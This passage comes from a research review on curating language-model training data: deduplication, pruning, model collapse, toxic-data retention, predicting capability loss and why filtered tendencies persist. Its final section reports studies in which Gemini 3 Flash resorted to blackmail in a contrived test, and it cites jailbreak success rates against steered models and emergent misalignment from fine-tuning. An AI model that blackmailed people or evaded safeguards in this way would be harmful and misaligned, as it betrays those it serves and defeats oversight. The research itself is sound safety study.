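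Removing near-duplicates from an image dataset deleted almost a quarter of it, but human judges slightly preferred the images from the model trained on the smaller set. That model also no longer reproduced training pictures in a test of 50,000 prompts. The judges rated images in general, so they could easily have missed a weakness in reading clocks. Removing copies from a text dataset also reduces how many times a model sees a fact. Losing exact copies should matter less than losing reworded versions, since repeating one wording does little to help the model use the fact.

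### Should a developer keep the hard examples or the easy ones?

Data pruning removes examples that a model supposedly doesn't need, so that training takes less computation. Most pruning methods rank examples by difficulty. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that whether it is better to keep easy or hard examples depends on how much data there is to begin with.

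They analysed a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The margin of an example is its distance from the boundary, counted as negative if it falls on the wrong side. Examples with a large margin are easy and those with a small margin are hard. With plenty of data, the easy examples are redundant, because the boundary's rough position is already established and the hard examples are needed to place it exactly. With little data, the hard examples give too little information about the boundary's general direction, and a classifier trained on them does worse than one trained on a random selection. A network trained on CIFAR-10 behaved the same way.

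With random data, the error of this classifier falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. With ideal pruning, it falls at least exponentially, provided that the developer keeps a smaller fraction of the data as the dataset grows. This faster improvement requires an accurate ranking of the examples. If the boundary used to rank them is tilted by 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, that threshold rises to 46%.

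In practice, the gains were smaller. On ImageNet, the best methods could discard about 20% of the pictures with almost no loss of accuracy. One of them used Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores and kept the highest-scoring pictures. Another grouped similar pictures and kept those furthest from the centre of their group, which tended to be outliers. Both do almost the opposite of a quality filter, which removes text for being unusual. Yet every method made rare classes rarer, and the researchers had to rebalance the classes to maintain accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score generally doesn't work when a developer keeps 30% of the data or less.

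There is less evidence for text. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) ranked strings in an artificial language by perplexity and kept the easiest, middle or hardest third. Two alternative training schemes produced a lower test loss than this pruning, but an artificial language lacks the obscure facts and dialects found on the web.

Pruning is harder to justify for languages with less text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens of filtered web text. When they kept only the top 10% of the Arabic text, they had to repeat it ten times to have enough, and when they kept the top 20%, they repeated it five times. Repeating the remaining text can't replace facts that appear only in the discarded text.

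### How model-written text loses the tail

Web pages increasingly contain text written by AI models, and later models are trained on it. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the work of Shumailov and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that repeated training on such text causes model collapse, in which rare events disappear first and the output later loses most of its variety.

Training models on other models' output can remove rare topics even if each model learns exactly how common every topic is. Suppose a model learns these frequencies from a corpus of a million documents, then writes a million new documents, choosing each one's topic at random according to those frequencies. A topic with one document in the original corpus has about a 37% chance of being left out of the new one. If each later model trains only on the previous model's documents, a topic that has been lost cannot return.

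| Documents on the topic at the start | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 5 rounds | Gone after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | Practically never | 0.2% | 3% |

If this continued forever, only one topic would remain. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that each topic's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

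Real models often lose the tail faster, because developers commonly set them to choose only among the most likely words. In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) found that one version of GPT-2 used rare words from 0 to 1.27 times as often as people do, depending only on this setting. They also tested ELF, which generates a whole passage at once instead of word by word. It used common words at almost the human rate but the rarest words at only 0.3 times that rate, and making the model six times larger didn't help. It sometimes replaced real names with invented ones, such as a Barcelona president called "Neyll". Standard measures of text quality did not detect the problem.

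Losing the tail also limits what scaling can achieve. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) examines this limit. In Michaud and colleagues' theory of skills, for example, if model-written text contains only the most common skills, neither a larger model nor more of the same text can reduce the loss caused by the missing skills.

### Does mixing in human text prevent the loss?

The usual reply is that developers keep their human-written text. *Context Collapse* cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who showed that adding model-written text to the original data, rather than replacing that data, limits how far later models drift. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists similar theoretical results for many kinds of model and concludes that collapse tends to occur when training includes too little natural data.

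In the example above, keeping the original million documents guarantees that no topic disappears from the corpus, but a topic's share can still shrink. If a developer adds nine million model-written documents and none covers a topic that had one document, that topic's share falls from one in a million to one in ten million. This matters much more if learning depends on a fact's share of the corpus than if it depends on the number of documents containing the fact.

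In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 216,307 radiology reports and trained each new generation only on the previous one's output. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in a sample of reports, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. Every generation started from the original GPT-2, so these losses came from the training data.

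Vocabulary size can also be misleading. When He and colleagues repeated the test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1,000 eye-clinic notes, the number of different words more than tripled, but the new words were mostly irrelevant, and terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

Including 25%, 50% or 75% real reports slowed the decline, and larger shares worked better. Generating more artificial reports did not prevent the decline. A 25% share was clearly too little to preserve the vocabulary, which ended at 43 words, or 93 when the researchers selected the better artificial reports.

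These conditions are harsher than those most developers face. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) treats one to three rounds with at most 50% model-written text as the practical case. In mid-2026, the essay *Dream machine* (2026) said the evidence that recent models had become more uniform was mixed. The effect on rare facts also depends heavily on how developers produce the text. A model that rewrites a document about a rare fact can make the fact more common, while a model writing freely will tend to leave it out.

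### Keeping some toxic text

If cleaning removes useful material, developers might do better to keep some text they dislike. Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic pages made models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at recognizing it. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4 and lowered performance on unrelated questions by 2.7%. Training on less data may explain some of that drop, but not all of it, because removing the 8% of pages that were least toxic raised performance by 1.7%.

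Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training data makes a model easier to control afterwards. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0 to 25% of the total. The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic in several ways:

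| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text. It worked best when 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and toxicity rose again at higher percentages. Strong steering made the 10% model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65 and still left the model less toxic than the strongly steered model trained without 4chan data, which had a loss of 2.88.

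Li and colleagues explain this with a small experiment in which a network had to represent 12 patterns in a space with only four dimensions. They measured each pattern's entanglement, the largest overlap between its direction and any other pattern's. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. If toxicity is rare in a corpus, its direction may overlap with the directions of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity could damage those concepts too.

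The argument works for tone because models learn to be rude from ordinary text anyway, and even the clean model scored 41.4. Developers have to suppress rudeness whether or not they clean the corpus, and this is easier when the model has a clearer internal concept of it.

An obscure technical fact is different, because a model that has never learned it has nothing to suppress, and adding documents that state it would teach it to the model. Suppression is also easy to undo, as the experiments on unlearning showed. Even with strong steering, prompts designed to defeat the safeguards succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 10% model and 46% of the time against the clean one. That improvement may be acceptable for insults, but not for instructions that could help someone build a weapon. The token-filtered medical models also showed that a model can refuse questions about a dangerous subject without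 knowing its details.

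## Can one predict which capabilities survive curation?

A developer who filters a corpus wants to know what the model will lose before paying to train it. The surest method is to train two full-size models, one with the filter and one without, but that costs more than the single run it is meant to guide. Researchers can make predictions more cheaply by extending trends from small filtered models, ranking corpora by training small models on them, or calculating how removing particular examples would change a model's output. So far they have tested these methods mostly on common abilities, and on models with at most a few billion parameters.

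### Extending a curve from small filtered models

A developer could copy the procedure Rathi and Radford used to measure the compute slowdown. They plotted loss on medical text against training compute, on log-log axes, for a series of unfiltered models and a series of filtered ones. They then used the unfiltered curve to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach each filtered model's loss.

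If both curves are straight lines on this plot, they are easy to extend. Suppose the unfiltered loss is proportional to C^−a and the filtered loss to C^−b, where C is compute and b is smaller than a because the filtered models improve more slowly. An unfiltered model then needs compute proportional to C^(b/a) to match a filtered one, so

compute slowdown ∝ C^(1 − b/a)

If b is half of a, using 100 times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times as large.

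Rathi and Radford trained every model plotted on their curves, so the slowdowns they report are measurements. A developer who extended the curves to a model a thousand times larger would be making a forecast, and no one has measured the error rate of such forecasts. The forecast would also fail if the trend is U-shaped, as Rathi and Radford suspect it might be.

Another weakness is that the curves predict loss rather than success at a task. Rathi and Radford tested their smaller models on medical questions, but even those trained on unfiltered data did too poorly for the scores to show whether filtering had worked. A curve could therefore fit a developer's series of models well even if they all lack the capability it is meant to predict.

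### Ranking corpora with small models

Companies routinely choose between corpora by training a small model on each and picking the corpus that gives the best results. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to the right choice. They prepared 25 corpora that differed in sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and repeated the training with different random seeds. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that looked better at a small size was also better at 1 billion parameters, using the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

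Comparing the results of models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the compute of the largest, if the amount of text is proportional to model size. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extending it. None gave better decisions than ranking corpora at one size with the same compute, although a curve can in principle predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size can't.

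The small models' accuracy in predicting the better corpus varied a lot between tests. Their predictions are useful only if the corpora produce differences larger than the random variation between training runs, which reached 2 percentage points for some of the largest models. On two programming tests, the small models solved so few problems that their scores were useless for choosing a corpus. When the researchers instead measured the probability that the models gave to correct solutions, about 80% of the choices were right. This did not help with two mathematics tests.

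Measuring probabilities might also help with dangerous knowledge, since a small model can assign a correct answer a slightly higher probability long before it can produce that answer. But a few documents about a rare subject will hardly change a small model. If a fact is too rare for the small model to learn but common enough for the full-size model, testing a filter on the small model will show no effect, even though the filter matters a great deal for the full-size one.

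The proxy's training settings can also change the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web corpus with a version with more of the repeated text removed. The original was better at one learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and worse at a slightly higher one. Developers tune the learning rate to their corpus, so Wang and colleagues argue that a proxy should predict which corpus is best after tuning.

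Their solution is to train proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. For one small training step with learning rate η, the change in test loss is approximately

−η × (agreement between training and test gradients) + η² × (effect of curvature)

When the learning rate η is very small, the second term almost disappears, and the ranking depends mainly on whether training on the corpus pushes the model in a direction that helps on the test text. Wang and colleagues checked this with 23 corpora and more than 20,000 training runs, including larger models that they tuned separately for each corpus. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at normal learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones.

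These are good results for choosing a general-purpose corpus, but the largest models again had only 1 billion parameters. A proxy trained this gently also learns very little, so it is better suited to comparing average loss than to predicting whether a model will acquire a rare skill. The best filter may also depend on model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies training when text is scarce, reports that the best filter for a language model can be no filter. It attributes this partly to how filtering interacts with the number of parameters, which a ranking at one small size would miss.

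### Calculating the effect of removing examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. A datamodel uses such estimates to predict the output from which examples are in the training set. Researchers can build one by training many models on random subsets and fitting a weight for each example, much as Feldman and Zhang estimated memorization scores. Influence functions need far fewer training runs, but the usual versions rely on rough approximations.

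Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence exactly. They give each training example a weight wᵢ, normally 1, which multiplies its loss. Their method then works backwards through every step of a completed training run to find how a tiny change in each weight would have changed the final output f. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, it adds up their separate effects:

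predicted change in f = −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the removed examples

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their predictions by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining, and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. When they removed 1% of the image dataset CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Part of this advantage comes from the test, which measures how one particular training run would have changed, whereas the earlier methods were designed to predict the average over many runs with different random seeds.

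The predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed 20% of the data. For each test example, the method also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so predicting the answers to 1,000 questions would take as much as at least 3,000 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to reduce this by estimating the scores for many test examples together. Ilyas and Engstrom's language experiments covered fine-tuning, not pretraining from scratch. The method analyses a finished training run, so a developer who hasn't yet trained the full-size model would have to apply it to a smaller one.

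A more basic problem for curation is that adding up the separate effects of documents can miss the effect of removing them together. Suppose ten documents state a fact and any five of them are enough for a model to learn it. Removing one document changes almost nothing, so each has an estimated effect near zero. Adding these estimates predicts that removing all ten will also change almost nothing, but the model would lose the fact. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda make a similar point about fine-tuning in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026), arguing that attribution is poorly suited to behaviours that any large enough part of the data can produce.

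Tests with random subsets don't reveal this problem. Removing a random 1% of a corpus leaves about 99% of the documents on every subject, while a safety filter is meant to remove nearly every document on one subject.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested several methods on a more realistic task. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on this mixture made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model on the rest.

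| How they chose the examples | Share of removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparing changes in internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| A simple classifier reading internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

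The influence functions, which used the same approximation as Grosse and colleagues, did little better than random removal. Having another language model read the examples worked best. This was an easy case, though, since all the harmful examples came from one source and looked alike.

### What decides whether a capability survives?

These tools can help a developer compare corpora or find suspicious examples, but they can't yet forecast the fate of a rare capability in a large model. For that, a developer has to reason from what the filtering experiments have in common. Five factors seem to matter most:

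1. **How well the model would have learned it.** In the protein study, filtering did the most damage where the unfiltered model was strongest. A developer can often check how well a model learns something by testing an earlier, unfiltered one.
2. **How many overlapping sources support it.** A leaky filter is more likely to remove every statement of an obscure fact than of a famous one. Developers can check this by counting the relevant documents that remain after filtering.
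3. **How much transfers from nearby data.** Filtered protein models, for example, kept more of their ability to predict a mutation's effect on stability than its effect on function. Small models trained without the target data can give a rough estimate, but larger models may transfer more.
4. **Whether someone can supply it in the prompt or through search.** O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous facts when the prompt included them. A developer can test this before the full run by giving an existing model the documents.
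5. **Whether a strong reasoner could work it out again.** This is the hardest factor to measure in advance.

The table applies these factors to three cases. The predictions are inferences, and no experiment has compared the three cases directly.

| | Isolated fact, such as a setting in one machine's manual | Technical field, such as virology | General skill put to harmful use, such as finding software flaws |
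|---|---|---|---|
| Learned without a filter? | Often not | Yes, by large models | Yes, very well |
| Overlapping sources | Very few | Many thousands | Much of the corpus |
| Transfer from nearby data | Almost none | Partial | Nearly complete |
| Restored by a prompt or search? | Yes, if the document is available | Largely, for questions that the documents answer | Hardly needed |
| Recoverable by reasoning? | Rarely, if the fact is arbitrary | Partly | Yes, and through practice |
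| Likely result of filtering | The model can't recall the fact | Large loss of knowledge, if the filter is broad and accurate | The skill mostly survives |

One can predict fairly confidently that a model will not know an isolated fact if the filter finds every document that states it. But developers would need to know in advance which facts are dangerous, because a filter based on a list of known facts will miss those that nobody thought to include.

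The prediction that general skills survive curation is about as secure. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, and influence results from Ruis and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning also draws on procedures found in many documents.

Technical fields are much harder to predict because the result depends heavily on where the developer draws the boundary. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out whole scientific or engineering domains has produced more durable safeguards than filtering out niche scientific topics. A narrow filter usually leaves closely related topics in the corpus, and a model can use them to infer part of what is missing or to relearn it quickly. A broad filter works better because it removes the related topics too, but the model also loses more harmless knowledge.

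It is also unclear whether filtering works better or worse on the largest models. A developer should therefore be much less confident about filtering out a field than about filtering out an isolated fact, even if the small-scale results look equally good.

### Could a model work out the missing knowledge?

Some researchers think filtering will stop working as models become better at reasoning. People discovered every dangerous technology before any document described it. They started from general science, made guesses and tested them. If a model still knows general science and reasons as well as those people did, it could repeat their discoveries. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove so much chemistry, biology or physics that the model would no longer be useful to scientists.

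The argument is strongest for knowledge that follows from general principles. A model that has learned mechanics can calculate the load on a particular bridge without a document about that bridge. The argument is weaker for results that people learned only by experiment. For example, people didn't deduce a drug's side effects from chemistry, and a model can't reliably deduce them either if many outcomes were equally plausible beforehand. The model would have to run experiments, or ask a user to run them, which takes time, equipment and skill.

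Partial knowledge may not be enough either. Suppose a procedure depends on ten details that a filter has removed, and a model works out each one independently. It gets the whole procedure right only if all ten are right:

| Chance of getting each detail right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A filter could therefore give strong protection even against a model that gets most details right. But the protection would disappear quickly as models improved from getting 80% of the details right to 99%. It would also be weaker if a user could test the details one at a time, because each failure would help the user correct the next attempt.

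A model that can search doesn't need to rediscover filtered information if that information is public. Preventing this requires other safeguards, such as training the model not to look the information up or monitoring it for attempts. Critics of filtering argue that if those safeguards work, a developer doesn't need the filter. This objection is reasonable when a company runs the model on its own computers and can watch how people use it. It is weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody is monitoring what they do. For these models, a filter at least forces an attacker to find the right documents instead of just asking the model.

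O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, takes a middle position. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models become more capable. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that make safeguards hard to remove through further training, though he expects the science to be difficult.

The controlled filtering experiments can't settle the dispute, because their language models had no more than about 7 billion parameters and were far too weak to rediscover much. One inexpensive test would use findings published after a strong model's training data ended, since these are missing from its training data as if a perfect filter had removed them. Researchers could ask the model to derive the findings without search, then compare its success on results that follow from theory with its success on results that required an experiment. New findings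 may be harder to derive than older ones, so the test could underestimate what a model could recover from a filtered field, but a high success rate would still be a clear warning that strong models could recover filtered knowledge.

### Why unwanted tendencies survive filtering

A tendency, or propensity, is something a model is inclined to do, such as flattering users or refusing requests. Removing a tendency differs from removing knowledge. A model that lacks a fact may be unable to answer, but a model that lacks examples of how to behave in a situation still has to respond in some way, and it will behave as it has learned to in similar situations.

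The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, says that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. It adds that researchers don't yet fully understand how training data relates to the capabilities that emerge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws a similar contrast between scientific knowledge and simple tendencies such as toxicity, as do Casper and colleagues. Both of these reviews cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent findings would be.

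Two studies from 2026 examined tendencies that models acquire during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when they learn to imitate example answers. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* argues that SFT produces many of the safety-related traits of Google's Gemini models.

Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that became more common, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by how much each seemed to encourage a behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most of the behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

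Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. Even with every bold marker deleted from the training data, the model used bold text as often as before. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model only on coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared.

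The researchers favour the explanation that the model had already learned to act like a typical AI assistant during its earlier training, which included many conversations and worked problems. On this view, almost any fine-tuning brings out the whole character, including habits that the new examples never show. Some of the measured change also came from the model getting better at staying on task. Even before fine-tuning, the model showed more of the behaviours when the researchers started its reasoning with "Okay".

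Refusing harmful requests was the clear exception. Removing the relevant examples reduced refusal, training only on code didn't produce it, and adding those examples to the coding data brought it back. Rosser and Lee think that fine-tuning taught the model to refuse but only brought out most of the other behaviours. That would fit the first two factors above, since few other examples supported refusal.

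Engels and Nanda studied why filtering fails by changing who wrote the answers. They looked at three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- It expressed negative emotion when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong.
- It doubted that the year was really 2026.
- It resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

They considered seven possible explanations. Mild examples of a trait might escape the filter, or answers written by a related model might carry hidden traces of that model's traits. The model might infer a whole character from its fine-tuning data, or adopt one it had learned in pretraining. The fine-tuning prompts might give too little guidance for the test situation, or might encourage odd behaviour. Finally, pretraining might have fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data could prevent it.

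To narrow these down, they took Gemini 3 Flash before its own fine-tuning and trained it on several sets of answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Flash still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a related model, but these traits largely disappeared when it was trained on the original Olmo answers, which came from other models. Pretraining had therefore not made these traits permanent. Hidden traces in Pro's answers are also an unlikely explanation, because they are thought to pass on traits only between models that started from the same parameters, and Flash and Pro did not.

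The researchers then changed only part of the data. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 where an answer involved role-play.

| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Did the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Yes, almost as strongly as before |

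Replacing the Gemini answers to 5 to 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but dropping those prompts entirely had almost no effect. The replacement answers gave the model examples of a different way to respond to such prompts. When the prompts were missing, the model apparently learned how to respond from Gemini's other answers. Engels and Nanda don't know whether it did this by inferring an overall character or by generalizing from milder examples remaining in the data.

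Blackmail was especially easy to transfer. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased the rate of blackmail. These prompts came from a safety dataset and were refused in at least one of the two sets of answers. The model trained on Olmo answers identified the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the others, so its lower rate of blackmail wasn't mainly due to missing the option.

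Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and it made little difference which model had written the answers. The cause may be Gemini's original prompts, frustrated answers to those prompts, or both. A developer who wants to remove a tendency may therefore have to change the answers and the prompts separately, retraining each time to see which change works.
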